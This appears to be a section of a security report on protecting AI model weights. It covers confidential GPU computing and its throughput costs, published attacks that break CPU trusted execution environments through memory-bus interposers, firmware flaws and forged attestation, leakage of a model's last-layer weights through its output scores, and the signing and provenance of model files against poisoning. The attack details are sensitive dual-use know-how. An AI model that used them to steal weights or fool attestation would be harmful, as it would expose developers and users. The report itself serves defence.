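4. The GPU fetches the data over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices. It checks that nobody has altered the data and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.
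5. The GPU's arithmetic units read the weights at full speed. If the model is spread over several GPUs, they exchange results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs.

Both ends count the messages sent through the bounce buffer and include the count in the encryption. A replayed message has the wrong count, so it fails the check.

The weights are unencrypted in the GPU's memory, so the GPU relies on a firewall that blocks the CPU from the protected region and on the difficulty of tapping memory sealed in the same package as the processor. Once an arithmetic unit has used the protected region, it can't access memory outside it, so a program can't write the weights to a shared area. The engines that copy data out encrypt it first. The GPU also disables its debugging port and performance counters, and gives the server's baseboard management controller only basic health information.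 NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

Gu and colleagues tested how well an H100 follows this design. They read the GPU's entire main register space from the host, and 99.78% of the fields returned zero in confidential mode. Another 1,042 fields still returned values, and NVIDIA doesn't document what most of its registers do. The host could also see when the driver sent certain commands to the GPU, and could reorder some of them, because NVIDIA encrypted the commands' contents but not the surrounding bookkeeping data. These leaks exposed activity rather than weights, but the team couldn't check how the weights travel because the NVIDIA software that moves them is closed-source.

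Bounce buffers slow transfers because the CPU has to encrypt and copy everything. A standard called TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine admit a device to its TEE after checking the device's identity and firmware. The device can then read the virtual machine's memory directly, while hardware encrypts the PCIe link. Intel's version is TDX Connect and AMD's is SEV-TIO. A white paper from Intel describes bounce buffers as an interim step toward this direct link. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support the direct link, and software support has lagged behind the chips. Linux gained initial support in February 2026. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested Blackwell servers that June, when the direct link was still unavailable on them.

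The largest difference between the chip generations is in the links between GPUs.

| Stage | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted by the Intel or AMD CPU | Encrypted by the Intel or AMD CPU | Inside a TEE that spans the rack, with NVIDIA's own CPUs |
| CPU to GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers; direct link planned | Encrypted |
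| GPU memory in use | Readable, behind a firewall | Readable, behind a firewall | Readable to the arithmetic units |
| GPU to GPU | Unencrypted | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs | Encrypted across the rack |

When a model answers prompts, each GPU keeps its own share of the weights and mostly exchanges intermediate results with the others. Someone who taps Hopper's NVLink would therefore learn about users' data first. But the intermediate results also carry information about the weights that produced them, and some training methods send the weights themselves between GPUs. Developers worried about physical access to their servers have good reason to prefer Blackwell.

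The NVL72 version of Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest platform, joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* describes a TEE that covers the whole rack and encrypts data on its high-speed links. Rack-wide protection matters for the largest models, which may not fit on eight GPUs.

### What the protection costs

Published estimates of the throughput lost to confidential mode range from almost nothing to more than a third. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured one Hopper GPU in Google's cloud. Asad and Grunseid tested up to eight B200s with confidential mode on and off on the same machine. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives results for the B300, a later Blackwell chip. The table shows how much throughput, in tokens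 per second, each system lost.

| Hardware | Model and number of parameters | Load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 7 billion | 10 new requests a second | 15% |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30 billion | 5 new requests a second | 17% |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34 to 39% |
| One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B, 72 billion | 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
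| Four B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion | 32 requests at once | About 3% |
| B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 397 billion | 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0 to 7.5% |

Wang and colleagues report larger gaps for the H100, 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide the difference by the slower, confidential throughput, while the table divides by normal throughput. NVIDIA was testing its own product, and Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so both have an interest in reporting low overhead. Asad and Grunseid also publish their unflattering results, including the 39%.

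That 39% comes mostly from software. A serving program normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the copy must pass through the bounce buffer, and the standard software made the GPU wait for the copy. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which cut the average time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as in normal mode. Because the software also differed, the table can't show how much better Blackwell is than Hopper.

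Two costs remain, and both shrink as the GPU does more computation for each command it receives or each byte it exchanges. The first is a fixed cost per command. Asad and Grunseid found that each command from the CPU to a single B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. If generating the next token for every active request takes n commands and normally lasts T, the extra time as a fraction of the total is:

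extra time = (n × 12 microseconds) / T

In a test, a 9-billion-parameter model answered eight requests at once. Each step took 4.51 milliseconds in normal mode and 6.79 in confidential mode. The extra 2.28 milliseconds matches about 185 commands and makes the step roughly 50% longer. With more requests at once, the GPU does more arithmetic per command. If the normal step grew to 15 milliseconds, the same 2.28 would add only 15%.

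Developers can also reduce n by using a *CUDA graph*, which records a sequence of GPU commands so that the CPU can launch them all with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

The second source of overhead is encryption between GPUs, which reduced NVLink's bandwidth by 11 to 18% for direct copies on B200s. This slows a model only while it is waiting for the links. If a job spent a tenth of its time waiting and encryption made that part take 15% longer, the whole job would take 1.5% longer.

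GPUs exchange far more data while reading a prompt than while generating each token of the answer, so the percentage performance loss is smaller for long answers. With eight B200s and prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss fell from 14.4% for 256-token answers to 1.1% for 2,048-token answers. The 1.1% figure is probably too low, since another single run of the same test gave 4.8%, and two sets of five runs gave 2.8% and 3.6%. The downward trend is more certain than any one figure. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and kept 94% of the throughput, because fewer GPUs had to exchange results.

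Loading the weights is much slower in confidential mode, at about 10 gigabytes a second for each GPU. At that rate, a GPU would need about 10 seconds to load 100 gigabytes. This delay hardly matters if the model then runs for days, but it matters a great deal if a server keeps switching models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested model switching on one H100 and found 45 to 70% higher throughput in normal mode than in confidential mode.

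Average losses can also hide a drop in maximum capacity. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the 30-billion-parameter model stopped gaining throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 in normal mode. They suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity for similar servers. A company that had tested only a lightly loaded server might run short of capacity at busy times.

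Confidential mode slows training more than it slows answering prompts, because GPUs exchange results constantly during training. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps took 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model on eight B200s, and 11% longer for a 43-billion-parameter model of a different design. Nobody can safely extrapolate from eight GPUs to large training runs, which use thousands of GPUs in many servers. In confidential mode, current systems can't send data straight from a GPU to the network card, so traffic between servers has to go through the CPUs and their bounce buffers.

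Rubin's overhead also needs its own measurements, although NVIDIA promises "near-native performance". In VentureBeat's comparison, the Rubin rack has 2.5 times the computing power of its Blackwell predecessor but only twice the NVLink bandwidth, so its GPUs may spend a larger share of their time waiting for data to cross encrypted links.

### Bugs inside the boundary

A TEE gives the serving program readable weights, so an attacker who takes over that program can read them. Memory encryption doesn't prevent this, because the hardware decrypts the data for whatever code is running inside the TEE. Attestation at start-up wouldn't reveal a later takeover.

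A user can attack the program by sending a malformed input that exploits a bug in the code that reads it. Someone who controls the host can also tamper with what the program receives from storage or the network. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of bugs in the small programs inside the TEE that look up addresses, open secure connections and request keys. They recommend leaving out everything the model doesn't need by starting from an empty software image, closing unused network ports and restricting the services that the TEE may contact. Restricting those services could also limit what an intruder can send out.

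New code in the serving software removed most of the overhead of confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs, but in mid-2026 it wasn't yet standard in the released versions. A developer has to review that code before adding its measurement to the approved list, or accept a slower server in the meantime. Confidential mode also disables detailed GPU profiling, which prevents one kind of leak but leaves engineers with less information when a server behaves strangely.

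### What the answers reveal

A model's answers must leave the TEE, and they carry information about the weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists outputs among the assets that need protection, because an attacker could use them to imitate a model or reverse engineer it.

Some of the leakage is exact. In simplified form, a language model's last step is:

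z = W × h

Here h is a list of d numbers that summarises the text so far, W is the last layer's weights, and z is a list of scores, one for each token the model could produce next. A model may have 100,000 possible tokens but a d of only 10,000. The lists of scores can then vary in only 10,000 independent directions, however many prompts someone tries. Anyone who collects slightly more than 10,000 complete lists can therefore work out d and calculate W up to an unknown d-by-d matrix. This reveals one layer out of many, and a developer can make this attack much harder by returning only the chosen token instead of all the scores.

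Intel suggests that approved software inside the TEE could restrict what users can ask and slow down suspicious accounts. The TEE would prevent the host's administrator from disabling these limits. But the hardware doesn't help the developer distinguish someone slowly stealing the model through queries from a legitimate customer who sends many of them.

### Accelerators that depend on the CPU

NVIDIA's confidential mode can't work without a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the CPU. The confidential virtual machine configures the GPU and holds the session keys, so an attacker who breaks the CPU's protection also gets past the GPU's. Gu and colleagues cite twelve studies that found flaws in AMD's and Intel's TEE designs. Thiergart and colleagues list the GPU's dependence on the CPU among the gaps between commercial accelerators and what the highest security level would require. They add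 that current chips can't stop an attacker from combining individually permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data.

*Ascend-CC* (2024), a research design, removes the CPU from the trusted computing base. It is built on Huawei's Ascend 910A, a *neural processing unit* (NPU), or chip specialised for running AI models. The accelerator itself blocks the host from accessing its memory, so the design can treat the CPU and everything running on it as potentially hostile. This resembles the single-TEE arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, in which the CPU only passes encrypted data along.

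A hostile CPU could still give the accelerator the wrong instructions, for example by leaving out a step or inserting one that copies the weights somewhere else. In Ascend-CC, the accelerator's firmware therefore attests the sequence of tasks as well as the individual programs. This addresses the combined operations that worry Thiergart and colleagues.

The researchers ran generative AI models on the prototype and concluded that the design is practical, but they tested it on only one older chip. Other manufacturers would have to change their hardware or firmware to copy it. The design also requires full trust in the accelerator's maker. A bug in the NPU's firmware would expose the weights, just as a bug in the CPU's TEE can today, although reviewers would have much less code to examine than in a whole virtual machine.

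## How have these hardware protections been broken?

Researchers have broken these protections by tapping the wires between a processor and its memory and by exploiting flaws in the firmware on which a trusted execution environment (TEE) depends. To tap the wires, an attacker must open the server, but the equipment can cost as little as about $50. To exploit the firmware, an attacker needs only control of the server's software, and the manufacturer can usually fix the flaw with an update. All the attacks described here are researchers' demonstrations, not thefts.

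### Attacks on the memory bus

A server keeps most of its working data on removable memory modules, and the wires between them and the processor form the *memory bus*. The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before it leaves the chip. An *interposer* is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and can monitor or alter the encrypted traffic.

In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2020) monitored the memory bus to observe which memory addresses a protected program was using. The processor didn't encrypt the addresses, and their pattern revealed information about the data. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, and that companies relying on trusted execution environments often dismissed physical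 attacks as expensive laboratory exercises.

Server processors had meanwhile become easier to attack. Intel's first TEE, SGX, protected parts of programs on desktop computers, and its memory encryption included a value that changed with every write. That design supported 512 megabytes of protected memory. To reach a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to *deterministic* encryption:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

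The same data at the same address now always produce the same ciphertext. Someone watching the bus can't decrypt the ciphertext, but can recognise when a value repeats, and can sometimes work out the value if the program only ever writes a few known ones. An attacker can also make the processor read an old ciphertext, which still decrypts correctly. The missing guarantee, that memory holds the latest value written to it, is called *freshness*.

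Four attacks have exploited these weaknesses since 2025. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| Attack | Hardware affected | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | About $50 | Access to SGX-protected memory; corruption or replay of encrypted data |
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | SGX attestation keys |
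| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |
| DDRop, 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | On TDX, a victim's private memory and forged attestation reports |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives the costs of the first two attacks. WireTap only reads traffic on the bus, while Battering RAM redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. KU Leuven (2025), where part of the Battering RAM team works, warned that someone who gained access through data centre maintenance staff could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

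TEE.fail matters more to AI developers because it reached the newer servers they use. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", its most trusted status. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes and describes a forged report with nonsensical measurements that passed verification as "UpToDate". Chuang's team also recovered signing keys on AMD's Zen 5 processors, despite a feature AMD had added to hide ciphertext from the hypervisor.

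The weights on a GPU are stored in memory that these boards can't reach, but the team got around the GPU's protection through the CPU. Using the stolen Intel key, they ran two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, without TEE protection. The applications still passed NVIDIA's attestation because the team could present a GPU report from a different computer as if it came from theirs.

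DDRop, which researchers disclosed in September 2026, drops selected writes to memory, so the processor continues with old data. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues say in *DDRop* (2026) that an attacker can install the board in minutes and do everything else in software. The board runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the bus down, which made them easier to notice. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes DDRop as the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read from it. The $159 cost excludes labour and research, but the team has published the board designs, so a later attacker can skip most of that research.

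### Attacks that need no physical access

In 2026, researchers also published several software attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP. Each assumes the attacker already controls the host, which is the situation confidential computing is supposed to withstand.

| Attack and month of disclosure | What the attacker controls | What the researchers obtained | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp, January | The host, with administrator rights | The ability to run code inside a confidential virtual machine | Low severity rating; server patches since July 2025 |
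| Fabricked, April | The host | Reading and changing protected memory; forged attestation | Firmware updates in November and December 2025 |
| BadFuse, May | The host and its stored firmware | The secret behind a chip's attestation keys | No further action |
| Mior, November | The hypervisor and boot firmware | Reading and changing protected memory; forged attestation | Security firmware dated August; platform firmware due in December |
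| Skyfall, November | The hypervisor | Data from inside confidential virtual machines | Microcode dated August; platform firmware due in November |

CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) lists AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected. SecurityWeek reported that AMD rated the flaw low severity. That rating is hard to reconcile with the attack's effect, because a host that can run code inside the virtual machine can read any weights the machine has decrypted.

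Fabricked and Mior both interfere with how data moves inside the processor during start-up. According to *Mior* (2026), the security processor's checks pass while important memory protections are still off. Tom's Hardware reported that Fabricked worked every time. *SKYFALL* instead recovers data that protected software has left in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used values.

The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* gives AMD's dates for the last two. Server owners get platform firmware from their server's manufacturer, so a fix may reach them well after AMD releases it. Attestation reports include firmware version numbers, so a developer can refuse to serve unpatched machines. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum value a verifier should require for each processor family.

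Intel's TDX is also vulnerable to software attacks. TDXRay, another 2026 project, traced the memory access patterns of TDX virtual machines from the host. The list of attacks on AMD may be longer partly because AMD published some of its firmware source code in 2023, which made the firmware easier to study.

BadFuse undermines the version check itself. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. These chips derive their attestation keys from a secret root seed in a way that should prevent old firmware from posing as new. In simplified form, firmware with security version v receives the value S(v), where:

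S(255) = root seed
S(v) = H(S(v + 1))

Firmware at version 10 can hash its value, S(10), to get S(9), S(8) and so on, but it can't reverse the hash to find S(11). An attacker who takes over version 10 therefore can't sign a report claiming version 11. Someone with the root seed can calculate all the values and sign reports for any version, including ones AMD hasn't written yet.

Shen and Qin extracted the seed using software alone, after exploiting a known flaw in code that AMD had built permanently into the chip. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on that already disclosed flaw. This is a weak answer, because AMD introduced the chain of hashes to keep customers safe even when old firmware had a known flaw, and BadFuse defeats that protection. A developer with valuable weights has good reason to exclude Milan servers that it doesn't control.

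### Flaws in signature checks and TPMs

*Microcode* is low-level code inside a processor that the manufacturer can update, and the processor should accept only updates the manufacturer has signed. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD's signature check used an insecure hash function. The resulting attack, EntrySign, let anyone with full control of the host load their own microcode without equipment or physical access. Shen and Qin write that it completely subverted the microcode root of trust. AMD issued fixes and raised the version numbers, so verifiers can detect unpatched processors.

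Attackers have also found ways into the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records a machine's start-up and can seal its disk encryption keys. In 2023, researchers compromised the firmware version of the TPM in AMD's consumer processors by disturbing the processor's voltage, which requires physical access. In 2026, Intel researchers reported a flaw that needs only software access. The flaw is in the reference code that the Trusted Computing Group gives to manufacturers, so it can spread to any manufacturer that copies the code. Club386's *AMD just confirmed its CPUs have a TPM vulnerability* explains that malicious commands could make an affected TPM reveal stored data or stop working. TechSpot reported that corrected code had existed for months before AMD published its bulletin about the flaw.

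### What a stolen attestation key allows

Extracting a chip's attestation key can give an attacker access to more models than stealing a single model's decryption key, because any computer holding the attestation key can pass as a genuine server and request other decryption keys. The attacker can sign evidence that combines the approved program's measurement, the broker's fresh nonce and a transport key from their own laptop. The signature is valid and the measurement is on the approved list, so the broker encrypts the model key for the laptop. Protections against replay and relay don't stop this, because the attacker isn't reusing anyone else's evidence.

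An attacker who extracts one server's key can use it to deceive many brokers. If 50 developers each accept any up-to-date Intel server, that one key is enough to fool all 50, and the attacker can keep using it after returning the server to normal service. A fake server can also attest that it is running a private service and then record every prompt users send.

The deception continues until someone revokes the key, and nothing in the forged evidence shows that the key needs revoking. Pogorelec notes that OPAQUE, the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest, refers its users to the research on physical attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

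### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD have responded to the memory-bus attacks by saying that their products do not address physical attacks. Intel left its earlier statement to that effect unchanged in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. It gave the same answer to the KU Leuven team's report on memory aliasing in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

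The companies are right that they published this limit in advance. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical primer, states that the design trusts whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the silicon or the memory bus. It's also reasonable to expect the host to restrict physical access to the machine.

But customers buy TEEs largely because they don't want to trust the host. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the purpose as separating who runs the chip from who controls the data, so that a cloud provider can't see what it is computing. The provider owns the server and employs the people who replace its memory modules. A TEE whose threat model excludes physical attacks protects the customer from the provider's software and remote administrators, but the customer still has to trust the provider to control its technicians.

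In a large, well-run cloud, that may be an acceptable compromise, because the people who manage the hypervisor rarely enter the data centre and an attacker would need both kinds of access. It makes much less sense when a developer sends weights to a customer's own building. The customer is the person the developer is worried about, and has the server, its administrator password and as much time as they need. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain networks that let anyone, anywhere, join with a TEE.

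The vendors also apply the limit inconsistently. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, yet AMD released firmware updates against it as an extra layer of defence. The reason for the difference may be practical, since AMD could address that attack with new firmware, while Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with a microcode update.

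### Possible defences and their costs

The simplest defence is a guarded data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that a tightly controlled site is harder to attack because the attacker has to install an interposer directly on the machine. An operator can require two people for every repair and inspect memory modules on arrival. These checks take staff time and slow maintenance, and they must work every time, since fitting the DDRop board takes only minutes. De Meulemeester and colleagues also warn that someone could plant a board during delivery and that governments could compel access. The guards also don't protect a developer from the operator, who employs them.

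A *tamper-responding enclosure* surrounds the hardware with sensors and erases its keys if someone breaks in. Banks already use small devices of this kind to hold cryptographic keys. A server full of GPUs is harder to enclose because it needs a lot of cooling and its parts fail regularly. Each repair would wipe the keys, and a false alarm could stop a model that was serving customers. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection into the back of its Versal chips. This protection doesn't cover the wires between a server's processor and its memory modules. Industry and government leaders consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a tamper-proof module for model weights eighth among the most important areas for work, and confidential computing fourth.

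Processors could also restore the freshness checks. One method gives each 64-byte block of memory a counter that increases with every write, and protects the counters with a tree whose root stays inside the processor. If each entry in the tree covers eight below it, 512 megabytes of memory needs eight levels and a terabyte needs 12. With 8-byte counters, the tree takes up about a seventh as much space as the data it protects. Real designs can pack counters more tightly and keep recently used ones on the chip, but reads and writes still take extra work. Owners would also have to buy new processors.

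Checking integrity without freshness isn't enough. TDX has an optional mode that uses cryptography to detect tampering. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that it would prevent them from altering another customer's virtual machine, but not from forging the launch measurement of one they had started themselves, and a forged measurement is enough to trick a key broker.

Another approach is to prove where a machine is. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse TEEs, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to show that a confidential virtual machine is running in a known data centre. Chuang and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which users accept only specific processors they know are in secure places. A key extracted from any other chip is then useless. Someone has to visit the sites, update the list as servers are replaced, and report honestly on both. Developers can also no longer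 use whatever hardware is available.

Location has become more important because ordinary attestation doesn't show which machine is at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that secures web traffic. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented a relay in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others. Encrypting a model key with an attested transport key is a different exchange, but a list of approved chips would make it safer too, because the broker would no longer accept a compromised server just for running the right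 software.

Requiring attestation from two manufacturers has proved weaker than it sounds. The TEE.fail attack did not require breaking an NVIDIA GPU's key, because the broker relied on software in the CPU's TEE to show that the GPU belonged to the same machine. The forged Intel report made that software appear genuine. Two attestations help only if the hardware binds them together, so that a GPU's report identifies the CPU it is connected to. A developer would still have to buy compatible parts and handle two sets of certificates and updates.

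Fast revocation limits how long a stolen key remains useful. The manufacturer has to withdraw the chip's certificate, and brokers have to check for withdrawals before every release. Frequent checks make the broker depend on the manufacturer's service, and revoking a whole family of processors would also shut out honest owners. The larger difficulty is detecting the theft, because Battering RAM leaves no trace and an attacker has little reason to announce an extraction. Revocation also can't undo an earlier release.

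### Which attackers the hardware still stops

The answer depends mainly on whether the attacker controls the host's software and whether they can touch the server.

| Attacker | Does the TEE still protect the weights? |
|---|---|
| Remote intruder who copies stored files or network traffic | Yes, because both stay encrypted |
| Another customer with a virtual machine on the same server | Yes, against these TEE attacks, which need control of the host |
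| Curious administrator using ordinary tools | Yes; the tools show only ciphertext |
| Intruder or administrator who controls the hypervisor and uses a published software attack | Usually, if the server has the fixes and the verifier checks for them |
| Technician with a few minutes at the server | No, if they also control its software or work with someone who does |
| Customer or operator who owns the server | No |
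| State that can intercept deliveries or compel the operator | No |

Confidential computing is therefore still worth using in a guarded data centre, where an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor must find another flaw. On a customer's premises, getting past it to steal the weights takes a few hundred dollars and some skilled work, which is very little compared with what a leading model is worth.

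## How can training data, code and model files be verified along the pipeline?

A developer can verify a file at each step of the pipeline by hashing it on arrival, comparing the result with a hash signed by a known producer, and checking a signed record of how the producer made the file. These checks matter even on servers with sound hardware protection, because a trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps a model secret whether or not it has been poisoned. The checks show where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since, but they can't show that it is harmless.

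### The four hand-overs

In a zero trust system, a request's network location is no reason to trust it, and developers can treat a file's location the same way. The pipeline repeatedly uses *containers*, which package a program with the libraries it needs, and *registries*, which store containers or models for servers to fetch. Hugging Face runs the largest public registry for models.

| Hand-over | Example of an attack | Check on arrival |
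|---|---|---|
| Dataset to training job | Someone adds documents after the data team has approved the set | The job hashes the data and compares the result with the signed hash |
| Code to container | A compromised build server inserts extra code | The cluster checks a signed record of the source code and the build |
| Checkpoint to registry | Someone uploads altered weights under the developer's name | The registry checks the developer's signature |
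| Registry to server | An intruder points the model's name at a different file | The server hashes the download before loading it |

For datasets, C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* adapts a standard for recording the origin of photographs and videos. The data's owner puts the dataset's hash in a signed credential. If the dataset has many files, one top-level credential can list them all.

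Programmers can sign each *commit*, or saved change to source code, but *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on only 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits. A training job that uses open-source libraries will therefore include a lot of code whose authorship nobody can verify cryptographically.

### Signing a model

A released model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration, a *tokenizer* that splits text into tokens, and often a *chat template*, a small program that arranges each conversation into the text the model reads. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing all these files together. The signing software lists every file with its hash in a manifest and signs the manifest. It stores the signed manifest in a separate file, so the developer doesn't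 have to repackage the model.

OMS works with a company's existing certificates or with a bare key, but a thief who steals a long-lived key can sign models for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this by issuing a new certificate for each signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the sequence:

1. The training workflow presents a token that proves its workload identity to Sigstore's certificate authority.
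2. The authority issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The workflow signs the model and records the signature and certificate in a *transparency log*, a public list that nobody can alter unnoticed.
4. It uploads the model with the certificate and proof of the log entry, so that others can verify the signature after the certificate expires.

If a rogue insider releases a model as if the company had signed it, the log makes the release visible, but someone at the company has to be watching the log to notice. Sigstore's claim that the log prevents such releases is therefore too strong. Users also need to specify whose signature they expect, because an attacker can obtain a valid certificate in their own name.

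Developers sometimes sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) shows that an attacker can then change the model's behaviour through unsigned templates and configuration files. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs stops this attack.

### Provenance records and bills of materials

A signature on a finished model identifies who released it, but not how they made it. *In-toto*, an open standard, provides a format for signed statements about each production step. Each statement lists the step's outputs by hash and makes a claim about them, such as which code and data went into them. The project's owner can also specify which steps must happen, in what order and who may perform them. A verifier checks that the inputs to each step have the same hashes as the outputs of the step before, so it can detect if a file was swapped between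 steps.

*Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts* (SLSA) grades how far a record of a software build can be trusted. Level 1 requires only that a record exists, so an engineer who slips in extra code could also write a false record. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. Level 3 also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps that engineers write. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) note in *Atlas* that developers have also begun to use SLSA for fine-tuning models.

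A *bill of materials* for AI lists the components of a model, such as its base model, datasets and software libraries. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, the developer can search these lists for every model trained on it. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage without cryptographic verification.

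Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose combining these tools in a gate that every outside file must pass. In-toto statements, signed through Sigstore and tied to the model's hash, describe the training. A CycloneDX inventory describes the release, including its file formats and scan results. The gate then admits, quarantines or blocks the file, much as a policy engine handles an access request. The paper presents a design and a test plan but no results.

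Most models on public registries lack the records such a gate would need. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% declared their training datasets and 29.6% named a base model. A company that required complete records would have to reject nearly all of them.

### A checkpoint with its records

Suppose a developer releases a checkpoint with the following records. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

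| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Files | Weights 8c41, configuration 27be, chat template 5f09 |
| Signature | The release service's signature on a manifest of all three hashes |
| Provenance record | The training platform's signed statement that weights 8c41 came from data d31a, code 60f7 and container b952 |

A user could compare the files with the hashes on the registry's web page, verify the release service's signature, or check the provenance record against a policy that requires data d31a and code 60f7, and each check would catch different substitutions.

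| Substitution | Hash on the registry's page | Signature | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty disk corrupts the weights | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| An intruder in the registry replaces the weights and the listed hash | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| The intruder replaces the chat template and its listed hash | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| The intruder substitutes an older signed release | Missed | Missed | Caught |
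| An engineer gets the release service to sign weights trained on unapproved data | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Someone poisons the dataset before the data team approves it | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The user can detect the older release from the provenance record because that release came from different code, but not the altered chat template, because the record covers only the weights. The user could also catch the older release by *pinning* the hash, which means writing 8c41 into their own configuration and refusing any other hash.

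The record can reveal the engineer's misconduct only if the training platform writes it without the engineer's involvement. An administrator who controls the platform could still forge a record.

### Attested training

*Attested training* addresses the dishonest administrator by keeping the signing key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). In *Atlas*, a prototype from Intel Labs, a program first hashes the dataset and any starting model and checks them against known-good values. The training then runs inside the TEE, whose hardware measures the system software. At the end, the program hashes the new weights and signs a record, which in simplified form is:

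record = Sign(TEE key, H(data) || H(code) || H(system) || H(weights) || H(earlier records))

The hashes of earlier records link the stages, so someone who receives a fine-tuned model can follow the hashes back through the base model's training to the preparation of its data.

Spoczynski and colleagues report that Atlas added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests. They fine-tuned only BERT (a small language model from 2018) and a model that ranks search results, so the result is weak evidence about a run on thousands of GPUs. They also list weak support for GPU attestation as an obstacle. Because the record depends on the TEE, an attacker who extracts a chip's attestation key, as researchers have done, could sign a false account of the training.

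Many clusters have older GPUs with no confidential mode, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full-scale training inside a CPU's TEE as often impractical. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents an alternative in which fine-tuning runs at full speed on ordinary accelerators. The trainer records hashes of the intermediate results, which it can't change later, and a CPU's TEE recomputes a sample of the work to check it.

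How well sampling works depends on how much the trainer falsified. If the verifier recomputes each step with probability p, and the trainer falsified k steps, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

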